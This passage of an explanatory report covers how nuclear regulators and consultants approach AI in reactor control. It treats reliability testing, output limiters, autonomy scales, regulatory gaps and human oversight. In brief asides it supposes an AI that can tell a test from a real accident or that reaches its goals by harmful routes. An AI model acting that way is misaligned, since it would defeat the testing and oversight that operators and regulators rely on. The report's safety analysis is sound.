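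Suitable data is also scarce. Real plants produce many records of normal running but very few of leaks, so the developers would depend heavily on simulation. Even a detailed simulator simplifies the plant, and Adelard warns that developers have little understanding of how small differences in the data affect the model. Developers can add extra examples of leaks to the training data so that the model learns to detect them, but leaks are then more common in the data than they will be in the plant.

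The next difficulty is that a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, so a reviewer has no equivalent of the second set of tables at Darlington. This weakens the production-excellence argument, which assumes that each stage of development exposes faults from the stages before it. It also weakens independent assessment. Analysts may be able to prove that the program running the model will not crash, but they can mostly judge the model's decisions only by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs.

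Conventional software can pass with relatively few tests because its behaviour between the tested points is predictable. If a trip works just above and just below its set point, testers have good reason to expect it to work at more extreme values. Learned models do not reliably behave this way, and Adelard notes that they can fail far from any boundary a tester would think to check.

After a model is retrained, earlier evidence about its behaviour may no longer apply. A programmer who finds a mistake in conventional code can correct it and trace which other parts the correction affects. Correcting a model usually means changing its data or training, which produces a new model that may behave differently on any input, including those the old one handled well. Even the order of the training data can make a significant difference. Adelard therefore expects developers to repeat the full validation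 after such changes. It sees a place for models that keep learning in service only where the plant could tolerate anything they might later do.

It seems reasonable to compare a learned trip with the machine it would replace, whose logic engineers can read, rather than with operators. Operators' reasoning is also opaque and changes with experience, but regulators can answer that this is partly why they do not let fast protection depend on operators. Where the rules do rely on people, they allow generous time, and the industry has decades of evidence about how people perform and fail.

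CNSC, ONR and NRC said in their 2024 paper that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They also wrote that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of their safety.

British work published since then has not overturned this. Adelard judged in March 2026 that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. Adelard's companion study, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates AI systems by how badly a failure would affect safety and whether anyone would detect it, but not by how often failures happen, because that may be hard to determine. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which does not represent a formal regulatory position, reports that research has yet to find suitable ways to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences.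 ONR finds assurance easier for a model that does one task and learned it from labelled examples, such as spotting defects in X-ray images of metal parts, because a person can check the result. It also sees signs that the design of the surrounding system could make some applications acceptable. There has been more progress, then, on managing AI failures than on measuring how often they occur.

### How many tests would be enough

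Testers can estimate how often a system fails without looking inside it. A standard method is to present the system with many demands, meaning situations in which it should act, and count the failures. The regulators' statement may therefore seem too strong.

The mathematics is short. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it handles *n* demands in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the tester wants to claim, with confidence *C*, that the failure probability is no worse than *p*. The run of successes must then be long enough that a system as bad as *p* would have had a chance of only 1 − *C* of completing it. Solving for the number of tests gives:

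*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Claim about the system | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at most once in 100 demands | about 300 | about 460 |
| Fails at most once in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| Fails at most once in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| Fails at most once in 100,000 demands | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

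The lower rows are the ones relevant to reactor protection. Under ONR's 2014 principles, one failure in 100,000 demands is roughly the best reliability that a designer can claim for even a simple system after allowing for common-cause failure.

A real plant could never supply this many demands, because at one a year, 46,000 would take 46,000 years. If each simulated accident lasted ten minutes, a single simulator would finish in about 320 days, and a hundred of them in little more than three. This many tests would therefore be inconvenient but feasible for a model that runs on ordinary computers.

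The formula's assumptions cause more trouble. One is that the tests are independent of one another, but a tester may learn little more from a thousand slight variations on one simulated leak than from the first.

It also requires the tests to represent the demands the plant will really face. Suppose the model always fails when a particular temperature sensor has drifted, which is the case in one of every 100 real demands. If the developers did not think of sensor drift, the test set may not include it. The model could then pass all 46,000 tests, and so satisfy the formula, but still fail 100 times as often as the licensee claimed. A model that could distinguish a test from a real accident would break the same assumption.

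Finally, the software must stay the same throughout the tests and afterwards. If the developers retrained the model every three months, a single simulator would never complete the 320 days of testing, because the count would restart each time. If the model fails once and the tester leaves it unchanged, the total for a claim of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence rises from about 46,000 demands to about 66,000. If the developers retrain it to correct the fault, the new model has no test record.

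Someone must also decide whether each answer was right. This is easy for the leak detector, because the simulator records whether there was a leak, but much harder for a system that writes advice or plans a sequence of actions. If a person needed five minutes to judge each answer, judging the answers from 46,000 tests would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

So the calculation can produce a number for an AI component, but its accuracy depends on assumptions that the licensee cannot easily check. This is probably the best way to understand the regulators' statement. The same assumptions apply to conventional software, whose developers also struggle to foresee every accident. But reviewers can read the logic of conventional software, so they do not have to rely on tests alone.

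A more capable model would only partly solve this. It might well fail less often, but proving a lower failure rate takes more tests. Showing that a model fails no more than once in a million demands, at 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure. The licensee might therefore be unable to prove that an AI system was safer than the trip system it replaced, even if it was.

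### Limiting what an AI system can do

If nobody can establish how often an AI system fails, a licensee can try to make its failures harmless. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI software's inputs and outputs, so that trust can depend on the wider design instead of the AI component. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which in some cases means using no AI.

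The earlier example of an AI system that keeps a reactor between 95% and 100% of full power shows how this could work. The AI system sends each power request to a simple limiter with fixed logic, which passes on any level within the band, reduces a request for 103% to 100%, and restricts how fast power may change. If the AI system stops responding, the limiter holds the last acceptable level and alerts the operator. A separate protection system, with its own sensors, trips the reactor if power or temperature goes too high. The licensee has to prove that the limiter and the protection system work and that the reactor stays safe at every level and rate of change the limiter allows, but it doesn't have to predict what the AI system will request.

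The limit can also be physical, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow. An AI system can also have a bounded role in protection. Adelard's *Route Map* describes, for example, an AI trip function with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If the AI system can trip the reactor but cannot prevent a conventional trip, a missed leak leaves the plant no worse protected than before the AI was added, provided that nobody has since weakened the conventional system. A false alarm shuts the plant down unnecessarily. ONR's principles put much the same limit on operators, who can start a trip but cannot prevent one.

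However, limiting each output separately does not guarantee that the combination is safe. An AI system that controls three valves could keep each within its permitted range and still leave one part of the plant without enough coolant. The licensee would need to show that every permitted combination is safe, which quickly becomes difficult as the number of outputs grows. Limits on individual values also do not prevent harmful sequences of actions. Adelard warns that learned controllers can be overly sensitive to noise in their inputs, which may make their outputs oscillate. A power level that moved back and forth between 95% and 100% all day would stay within the limits but wear out the equipment.

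A limiter is also better at stopping harmful actions than at supplying missing ones. If an AI system that selects which pumps to start after an accident selected none, the limiter would have no excessive output to reduce. A conventional system would have to determine which pumps were needed, and a plant with such a system might not need the AI.

An input monitor can switch the AI system off when the plant moves outside the conditions in its training data, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting this. It also cautions against treating a model's "confidence" score as a probability. The score usually comes from the same model whose reliability is in doubt.

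The frequency of AI failures matters even when a strong protection system backs up the AI. If the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the AI controller causes one demand a year, the two will fail together about once in 10,000 years. If the controller causes 20 demands a year, they will fail together about once in 500 years. The licensee therefore needs an upper limit on how often the AI system fails, which is much easier to measure than the reliability of a trip system. Three years of representative operation without an AI-caused demand would support a claim of no more than one a year, at 95% confidence, if the model did not change.

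Making an AI system safe can also conflict with making it useful. Adelard observes that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator could replace the AI system without causing a hazard. British law requires the licensee to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, so the licensee would also have to explain why the AI system is better than a conventional controller. Wider limits give the AI system more chance to be useful, but they leave more behaviour for the licensee to justify. A more capable system could make that justification harder by running the plant close to the limits far more often than a human crew would, if it found that the plant produced the most there. Engineers who had assumed that the plant would rarely reach those limits would have to reconsider how much margin they contained.

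When a limiter or monitor rejects an AI system's output, something else has to take over. Adelard thinks this will usually be a person, because a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do the same task. But if the handover comes during a fast fault, the British and Canadian time limits apply, and the safety case cannot rely on the person either. The plant then needs a safe state, such as a shutdown with automatic cooling, that simple equipment can reach without the AI system or the crew. Reactor control usually has such a state. For a task without one, limiting the AI system's outputs would not be enough, and the licensee would have to prove that the AI itself is reliable.

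## What the regulators have said about AI itself

The rules on operators, protection systems and software apply to AI only by implication. All three regulators have discussed AI by name, mostly in strategies, policy papers and contractors' studies. None of these documents places a legal duty on a licensee, but they show how the people who review applications are likely to read the binding rules.

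### The joint paper of 2024

The closest thing to a shared position is the paper on AI that CNSC, ONR and NRC published in September 2024. Its disclaimer says that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future rules on AI would go through each agency's usual process. The regulators have also not agreed to accept one another's decisions. If one of them accepts an AI system for a particular job, the others may still want to assess it themselves, so a supplier with an approval in Canada could not assume that ONR would accept the same system in Britain.

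The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI decides for itself. This produces four regions:

| | A person decides, with help from AI | AI decides, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: a tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system | Region four: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
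| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: a tool that proposes cuts to turbine maintenance | Region two: a tool that makes those cuts itself |

The regulators give one example for both regions one and two, the turbine-maintenance tool described earlier. The natural reading seems to be that the tool's region depends on who makes the final decision.

Regions three and four differ in how much time there is to check the AI's output. If an AI tool helps design an emergency cooling system, engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. The regulators expect that check to be robust, because an unnoticed error could end up in a safety system. If an AI system adjusts the reactor continuously, a person may in principle be able to check each output, but only after the plant has acted on it. The AI then has to work properly, or more dependable equipment has to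 handle its failures.

Because the boundary depends on whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time, a tool can cross it without gaining new authority. Suppose a team needs three weeks to check a design and the AI tool produces one a month. If a better model produces one a day, the team must leave most designs unchecked or check them badly. The tool still only makes proposals, but nobody can verify them within a reasonable time, which is how the regulators describe region four. More capable AI is likely to cause this problem often, since fast output is much of its appeal.

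The consequences of a failure can also be hard to judge. The turbine tool is in the low-consequence half of the chart, yet the regulators use it to show that an AI system's mistakes could lead to extra reactor trips. A licensee therefore cannot classify an AI system just by the equipment it works on. Reusing a model raises a similar problem. In the regulators' example, a computer-vision system watches for fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role, and the owner wants to use it in a room full of safety equipment. A missed fire would matter more there, and the model may perform worse in a room that its developers never considered.

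The regulators set no requirements for the four regions. They suggest that region one may allow more flexibility, and that the consequences of failure may be so severe for some uses that a licensee would find AI very hard to justify. They also note, without taking a position, that a person may or may not be responsible for what a machine decides, and that this could have "profound impacts" on operator licensing and rulemaking.

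### Two scales of autonomy

The paper's discussion of autonomy builds on five notional levels that NRC staff set out in the agency's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. The plan belongs to the NUREG series of staff reports, which cannot create binding requirements. In March 2026 the consultancy Adelard proposed a similar scale with four levels to ONR. Adelard's reports are advice and do not commit ONR to anything.

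| What the AI system does | NRC level | Adelard level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the plant uses no AI | 0: AI not used | None |
| Supplies information or guidance | 1: Insight | Information |
| Recommends an action for a person to review | 2: Collaboration | Advice |
| Decides and acts, with some human oversight | 3: Operation | Limited control |
| Decides and acts, with little or no human oversight | 4: Fully autonomous | Full autonomy |

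The two scales match only loosely at the top. The NRC separates levels 3 and 4 by whether a human supervises the machine, while Adelard looks mainly at how much the machine can do. On Adelard's scale, a system with limited control might work one actuator, or change one setting up to a fixed limit, while a fully autonomous system plans complex sequences that affect several connected systems. An AI system that started up an entire plant while a full crew watched would be at level 3 for the NRC but fully autonomous for Adelard. One that adjusted a single valve with nobody watching would be at level 4 for the NRC but closer to limited control for Adelard.

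To reach a lower level on the NRC's scale, a licensee could assign someone to supervise the system, even if that person could not follow what the system was doing. On Adelard's scale, the licensee would have to reduce what the system can do. Adelard's scale seems the better test of human control, although it may understate the risk from one unattended valve that the plant badly needs.

The lower end of the NRC's scale also mixes autonomy with consequences. Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect safety, security or plant control, while level 2 covers recommendations that could. An AI system that summarised the state of the reactor for the crew has no obvious place on the scale, because it would make no recommendations, yet a wrong summary could still affect safety. Adelard classes such systems under "Information" and warns that operators may find missing or biased information much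 harder to spot than wrong information.

In its companion route map, Adelard rates the risk as low for information and advice, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. These ratings are relative, and a system that only gives advice could still be high-risk if it might mislead operators about a critical operation.

Full autonomy gets the highest rating partly because people specify such systems by setting goals to reach and states to avoid. They can easily forget to rule out a harmful way of reaching a goal that any human reader would have known to avoid. Adelard also thinks it unlikely that anyone could list every sequence of actions such a system might take, so a monitor could respond only after the plant had entered an unsafe state. Until assurance methods improve, Adelard expects full autonomy to suit only applications where everything the system could do is safe, such as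 a robot confined to an enclosed space. It advises first developing assurance methods for limited control.

### Choosing how much oversight a system needs

Adelard names three main factors that determine how much human oversight an AI system needs:

- **How critical the function is.** Oversight should be in proportion to the risk from a failure and to how much failure the rest of the system can tolerate. For some highly critical functions, AI will probably not be an option.
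- **How autonomous the system is.** People may be able to oversee a highly autonomous system only by reading logs or making periodic checks. A licensee might then have to reduce the system's autonomy until operators have adequate control.
- **What the interface allows.** The screen, the records and the procedures together determine whether an operator can find out why the system did something.

Adelard then describes three forms of oversight taken from European Union policy. With a human in command, the AI acts only when someone asks it to, and only on specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in all decisions, or at least the key ones. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but would keep a human in command for more critical uses, or for a trial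 period before the AI gets more autonomy.

However, Adelard says that a human in the loop may not suit rapid decisions. The controller described earlier adjusts reactor power every five seconds, so the arrangement would suit it only if choosing the permitted power range counted as the key decision.

### The American study of regulatory gaps

In its plan, the NRC promised to establish suitable requirements for different degrees of autonomy. As a first step, in June 2023 the agency began a study of whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, carried out the study, and the report came out in October 2024. The NRC says the report covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides.

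Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes the method. The researchers started with the guides, because these are often more detailed than the regulations. They asked whether a licensee could use AI within the scope of a guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave enough help with evaluating the AI. They then searched the regulations for conflicts. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories:

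| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that an operator or technician does a task that AI could do |
| Special computations | Guides offer too little help with judging calculations that use AI |
| Testing before and during first operation | AI systems may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect people in a control room that might be empty |
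| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out routine checks |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides apply, but AI may need additional guidance |
| Radiation safety support | Guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should train for if AI works some of the controls |

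Periodic testing is the category with the most guides. Because guides are not binding, a gap in one does not prohibit anything, but it leaves licensees without an easier route to approval. Gaps in the radiation safety category may be more serious because those guides reflect underlying NRC requirements.

The study's most important finding for human control is that most of the regulations require the licensee to complete an action without saying that a human must do it. If a rule required a licensee to test a pump every three months, for example, an AI system could apparently run the test. The main conflicts with using AI are in rules that mention or imply a human role. The regulations also leave open how a licensee does its calculations, except that they call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of how easily metal fractures.

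This finding applies more to the work around the control room than to the control room itself. The rules that do specify people include those on who may manipulate the controls, how many operators a shift needs and who may approve a departure from the licence. A few rules govern the most important decisions, so a count of regulations is a misleading measure of how much human control the American rules require.

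If a rule doesn't mention AI, that also doesn't mean anyone considered AI and decided to allow it. A rule on testing pumps was probably written with a technician in mind, who would stand next to the pump and might also notice an oil leak or an odd noise. An AI system could carry out the test exactly as the rule requires and miss both.

### What the NRC did next

The institute suggested that new guides on issues common to many uses of AI might be more practical than inserting passages about AI into existing ones. It recommended guidance on four topics:

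- the quality of data
- testing that covers rare events
- fail-safe design
- the testing and documentation of AI calculations.

It also recommended that the NRC look at how other federal agencies handle AI and run a pilot programme.

In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), the NRC data scientist Matt Dennis described the regulations as "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". The agency was nevertheless considering more concise requirements. By September of that year, an NRC working group had discussed nine ways to proceed, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, divided into preferred and less desirable options:

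| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A NUREG report | Revising existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus standards for AI |
| Interim staff guidance | Leaving regulations and guidance unchanged |
| A desk guide for NRC staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | |

The group based this ranking on the known uses of AI in the industry and how mature the technology was. None of the five preferred options would bind a licensee, so the group was mainly deciding how to explain existing duties and had little interest in adding new ones.

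It recommended that each subject area choose the kind of document that suited it. A desk guide might help inspectors, for instance, but not someone writing a cyber security plan. One planned document was a research letter based on an exercise with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories. The agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* describes that exercise as a preliminary safety analysis of machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. Dennis also acknowledged that until guidance exists, both the applicant and the reviewer have difficulty judging whether an application is complete, so the group encouraged early meetings.

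A year later, the NRC does not seem to have issued AI guidance specifically for licensees. It published a new AI strategic plan in September 2025 and held another workshop on 15 September 2026, where officials said they would refresh the strategy again. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the refreshed version is months away and will cover goals for 2027 and beyond. Most of the officials' remarks concerned the agency's own office work, such as helping reviewers find information faster. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, did address AI at nuclear plants, saying the agency needed to understand what a system does and how it could fail. She added that the NRC was evaluating where its regulatory approaches might have to change.

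The NRC has started replacing "AI" with "SI" in its communications because of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to the agency's *Super Intelligence* page, both terms refer to the same technologies unless otherwise indicated. This could confuse readers, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, whereas the NRC's term also covers systems such as a model that flags a worn bearing. The new name does not appear to change what licensees must do.

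### British policy and research

ONR set out its policy in April 2024, after the government asked regulators how they would apply five general principles for AI, including safety, transparency and accountability. ONR (2024) replied that its framework is technology-neutral, so AI is subject to the same principles as any other technology. The explanation it expects from a licensee depends on how much safety relies on the AI. If conventional measures already control the risk, the licensee only has to show that an AI failure could not cause harm. If the AI performed a critical function, ONR would expect a much fuller explanation of how it works. At the time, no civil licensee was using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function.

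The policy also shows that ONR worries about too much caution. It thinks some companies keep using less effective methods because they assume the regulator will reject new technology. Workers can raise concerns with ONR about a licensee's use of AI or its failure to adopt it.

To support its approach, ONR cited research it had commissioned in 2021. Adelard's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) examined where AI might disrupt the Safety Assessment Principles. According to ONR, the consultants found ONR's approach "fundamentally sound" but suggested some enhancements. This finding calls for some caution because it covers the regulator's general approach and predates ChatGPT and the rapid spread of language models.

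British inspectors judge whether a licensee has done enough partly by comparing its measures with established good practice. After a 2023 trial, ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. Inspectors could therefore have little to compare a licensee's evidence with, even if their approach is sound.

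Adelard's 2026 route map is largely a plan for filling this gap. It has three overlapping phases:

- In phase 1, lasting one to two years, researchers identify what is missing.
- In phase 2, lasting one to five years, ONR updates its principles and accepts the first AI systems for uses where little depends on their reliability.
- In phase 3, lasting three to ten years, licensees become able to justify more critical systems, including AI in control rooms.

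Nearly five years after the first version of the route map, Adelard thinks the industry is still in the early stages of phase 1. It says the pace will depend on how much the industry wants to use AI.

Adelard recommends adding material on data to the Safety Assessment Principles. It also suggests considering more detailed forms of argument in place of the current two-part case for safety software. So although the approach was sound overall in 2021, it may still need substantial additions to cover AI.

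Adelard would introduce AI gradually, starting with systems that have little direct effect on safety, such as maintenance predictions and chat assistants. AI whose outputs conventional equipment can limit would come next, followed by AI that is harder to limit but has a safe state to fall back on. Safety-critical AI would come last, under restrictions such as not allowing fully autonomous AI without effective human supervision. That restriction is probably the closest any of these documents comes to a rule on human control, but it is only an example in a consultant's research agenda.

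In 2024, ONR promised its inspectors new guidance on AI within twelve months. Since then, it seems to have published mainly reports of research and trials, such as the image-analysis project that ONR (2026) led with other British regulators. Licensees may not wait for the guidance, since ONR (2026) expects in its new strategy that AI applications will move "from concept to reality". Internationally, Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts wrote a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

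### Canada

The CNSC has published less on AI than the other two regulators. It commissioned research after hearing concerns that the industry's interest in AI had outpaced the regulator's ability to set requirements. The main example in *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications* is predictive maintenance, in which an AI system decides when a part needs replacing. This could save operators a lot of money, but it posed a regulatory risk because regulators knew too little about AI. The study's purpose was to find out how AI could fit within nuclear regulation and how the CNSC could get the expertise to assess it.

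The 2024 joint paper seems to be the CNSC's most substantial public position since then. The CNSC continues to work on AI with the NRC and ONR, but this work has not produced a Canadian REGDOC on AI.

In 2022 the Canadian government proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Parliament does not appear to have passed a replacement. The requirements for a Canadian licensee that wants to use AI therefore come from the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, its own licence and the REGDOCs in its licensing basis. This gives the CNSC considerable discretion, because it can put conditions on AI in one plant's licence without writing a rule for every plant.

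### Whether AI should have its own rules

All three countries currently regulate a technology by what it does in a plant. The NRC states explicitly that it does not regulate AI as a standalone technology, and it considers the current framework generally sufficient.

There are good reasons not to write a separate rule for AI. If a cooling pump stops when the reactor needs it, the danger is the same whether a learned model or a faulty relay stopped it. A licensee has to prove that its plant is safe, so it must deal with the peculiarities of AI even without a separate rule. Such a rule would also need a definition of AI, and the regulators' own definitions differ. The NRC's 2023 plan covers machine-based systems that "go beyond defined results and scenarios", while the joint paper covers technologies that learn from data or experience. A rule that defined AI by learning could include a simple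 statistical model that predicts bearing wear but exclude a conventional program that is much harder to understand.

At the NRC workshop described in Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, also argued for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while keeping plants safe. Industry participants asked the NRC to consider sandboxes, where companies and the regulator could work through safety-related uses of AI together, apparently because flexible rules alone were not giving them enough certainty.

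The strongest argument for AI-specific material is about evidence. Technology-neutral rules work well when reviewers know what good evidence looks like. For a learned model, reviewers must also judge its training data, the effects of retraining and its behaviour in rare events, which older software standards barely cover. Guidance could solve much of this problem without a change in the law.

Guidance is less useful for deciding what people must do. If a rule only requires the licensee to complete an action, the licensee can replace people with AI one task at a time. One AI system might schedule pump tests, another read the results, a third write the report and a fourth decide which repairs can wait. Each change could be reasonable on its own, and none of these jobs requires a licensed operator. But after several years, the plant might have few people who understood its pumps well enough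 to notice when the AI was wrong. Adelard similarly warns of a slow loss of safety skills across the industry. More capable AI would speed up this loss because it could do more of these tasks well enough to pass review.

A general rule that a human must control AI would be a poor solution. A strict reading could prevent a robot from taking over dangerous glove-box work, while a loose one could let a licensee comply by having someone click "approve". It would be more useful to list the decisions that a person must make and to require that the person have enough time and information to make them. The American rule on departing from the licence in an emergency already reserves that decision for a person by requiring a senior operator's approval. Extending that protection to other decisions would take binding text, which regulators in Britain and Canada could add through licence conditions. In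 the United States, a requirement for every plant would normally mean a new rulemaking, which the NRC's working group placed among its less desirable options.

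## Keeping human oversight effective

A person with the authority to overrule a machine may still lack the information or practice to do so in time. Human factors engineering deals with this problem by designing tasks, displays, staffing and training around what people can reliably do. American regulators began to demand it in earnest after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### What Three Mile Island changed

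On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system had signalled the valve to close, but when it went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. More than a hundred alarms were going off, and the crew cut back the emergency cooling because other instruments gave a misleading indication of the water level.

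Section 50.34(f) of the NRC's regulations, adopted after the Three Mile Island accident, requires new reactor designs to have a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles". It also requires a console that displays the main safety parameters, automatic indication of bypassed safety systems, and a direct indication of whether relief valves are open. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) traces the equivalent requirement in Part 53 to the same accident.

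An AI system could recreate the problem with the light. If its display reads "core cooling is adequate", the operator sees the result of a calculation that may use data from a faulty sensor. The direct indications would still be on the panel, but a crew that had come to rely on the summary might not look at them.

### The American review process

NRC staff check whether applicants meet the requirement using the agency's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), which isn't binding on applicants. It covers new plants, control-room modifications and changes to the human actions that matter most for risk. Its twelve elements run from planning to monitoring the finished plant. Suppose an applicant wants to equip a new control room with an AI adviser that diagnoses faults and recommends actions.

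The technical work starts with operating experience. The applicant studies earlier designs and interviews plant staff about problems such as failed displays and faulty automation. If the predecessor plants did not use a technology, the applicant should look at other facilities that already do. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes one possible source of such experience, a learned controller in the chemical industry that kept the level in a tank steady where a conventional controller could not be used. Its record would be useful evidence about tank control, but would provide little evidence about how a crew responds to bad advice.

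The next step is function allocation, in which the applicant lists what the plant must do to stay safe and assigns each function to people, automatic systems or a combination, based on the strengths of each. CNSC, ONR and NRC add that when a machine is given a function, someone usually has to monitor it, which is especially hard with AI because nobody can yet reliably identify its limits and faults. In this case the AI system would make the diagnosis and the crew would check it, and checking a diagnosis may take nearly as much knowledge as making one.

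In task analysis, the applicant then breaks each human function into tasks and identifies the alarms, information and controls each task needs. For the AI adviser, the applicant would have to determine which instruments could prove a diagnosis wrong and how long they take to read. The applicant also identifies the human actions most important to safety, so that designers can concentrate on preventing errors in them and helping people recover from errors that occur. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* that a companion NRC method for reviewing changes to human actions may miss some important ones, such as returning a valve to its proper position after a test. An AI system that took over checking such work could therefore escape close attention.

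Designers use the results of the task analysis to develop the interface, procedures and training. Bye thinks it is probably impossible to explain an AI adviser's inner workings, but designers may be able to show the reasons for its conclusions. For example, a screen might list the readings that support a diagnosis next to those that contradict it. CNSC, ONR and NRC also suggest alarms for questionable performance and displays of the AI system's uncertainty, although a model's own confidence score would be a poor basis for either.

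The applicant then tests the design in three ways:

- **Task support verification** compares the interface with the task analysis to make sure that everything operators need is there.
- **Design verification** compares the interface with human factors guidelines.
- **Integrated system validation** tests whether people, equipment and procedures work together safely, normally with crews in a simulator.

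The applicant assesses any shortcomings and corrects the important ones. It then checks that the finished plant matches the tested design and monitors human performance to make sure the validation's conclusions stay true.

One goal of the process is to avoid giving operators too much or too little to do. An accurate AI adviser could easily relieve an excessive workload but leave operators with too little to do.

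The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) notes that the staff wrote NUREG-0711 for large light-water reactors. The 2026 document gives reviewers a way to adapt their work to newer designs.

### The British and Canadian approaches

ONR's current Safety Assessment Principles (2014 edition) cover many of the same topics. ONR expects the licensee to analyse tasks important to safety, justify how safety actions are divided between people and equipment, and provide suitable interfaces. It also expects designers to minimise the plant's dependence on human action to maintain or recover a safe state. The American model puts more emphasis on matching each function to the strengths of people and machines.

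ONR's preference supports conventional automatic protection, but its implications for an AI adviser are less clear. The adviser might leave operators with less to work out themselves. But if safety depends on someone catching its mistakes, the plant still depends on a human action, possibly a harder one than before.

In Canada, REGDOC-2.5.1 covers human factors in design. It replaced separate guides on planning human factors work and on verification and validation. An American reviewer would recognize this sequence, from planning through to validation.

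The main practical difference is probably how the regulator judges the work. NRC reviewers have detailed published criteria for each step, while a British inspector judges whether the licensee's overall argument is good enough. A British licensee may have more freedom to design a suitable test for an AI adviser, but it will know less in advance about what ONR will accept.

### How oversight breaks down

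Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right, can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a fault because the machine did not report it. A closely related problem is complacency, in which the operator stops monitoring properly because the machine usually works, and is then no longer an effective backup. Operators who distrust a good system, on the other hand, waste time second-guessing it.

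Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next. People tend to lose it when they only watch. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, cites a 2000 experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley in which people lost more situation awareness after an automation failure when the level of automation had been higher.

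Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Bye, who works at the Halden project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, asks whether a generation of operators who have only ever monitored would be able to intervene at all. This would be worse than skill decay, because refresher training can restore a lost skill, but these operators would never have learned the skill in the first place.

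One possible remedy is adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does as conditions change, for example when the operator's workload gets too high. The NRC has studied it as a way to reduce all three problems. However, the crew also has to keep track of the machine's changing share of the work.

### What the experiments show

The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility has tested how people work with different amounts of automation. Watkins and colleagues describe two experiments on a simulated control room for a pressurised water reactor. In each session, one participant worked in a crew of three with researchers who played the senior operator and the other reactor operator from a script. The researchers also removed the simulator's physics models so that every participant met the same sequence of events.

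In one experiment, participants worked through an emergency procedure for a loss of all AC power, which required them to check the state of a control or reading, watch instruments for abnormal values, and operate controls. They also had to acknowledge changes on a separate gauge, so the researchers could measure their spare attention. The experiment compared two levels of automation, "management by consent", in which the automation acted once the operator approved, and "management by exception", in which it carried on by itself unless particular circumstances required the operator. The other experiment used a procedure for adjusting power to match grid demand, and the researchers varied the workload.

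The higher level of automation did not consistently reduce workload and in some cases increased it, mainly by putting participants under more time pressure. The effect was most noticeable in simpler tasks. Responses were faster in some situations but not in all types of task. Participants reported about the same trust in the automation at both levels. Those who had expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and performed less consistently.

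A licensee therefore can't assume that operators who no longer approve each step will have more attention to spare. But these experiments tested automation that followed a written procedure, so participants could find out what it was supposed to do next. The results are good evidence about the burden of supervising a machine, but only weak evidence about people's ability to recognise bad advice, because an AI adviser may recommend something that no procedure contains.

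The choice of participants adds to this doubt. *Novices as models of expert operators*, another account of the facility's work, explains that the NRC and the University of Central Florida use college students as stand-ins because trained operators are hard to recruit. In earlier studies there, novices and operators had similar workloads on tasks that depend on practised skills or fixed rules, after the researchers cut the number of controls on the novices' panels by 43%.

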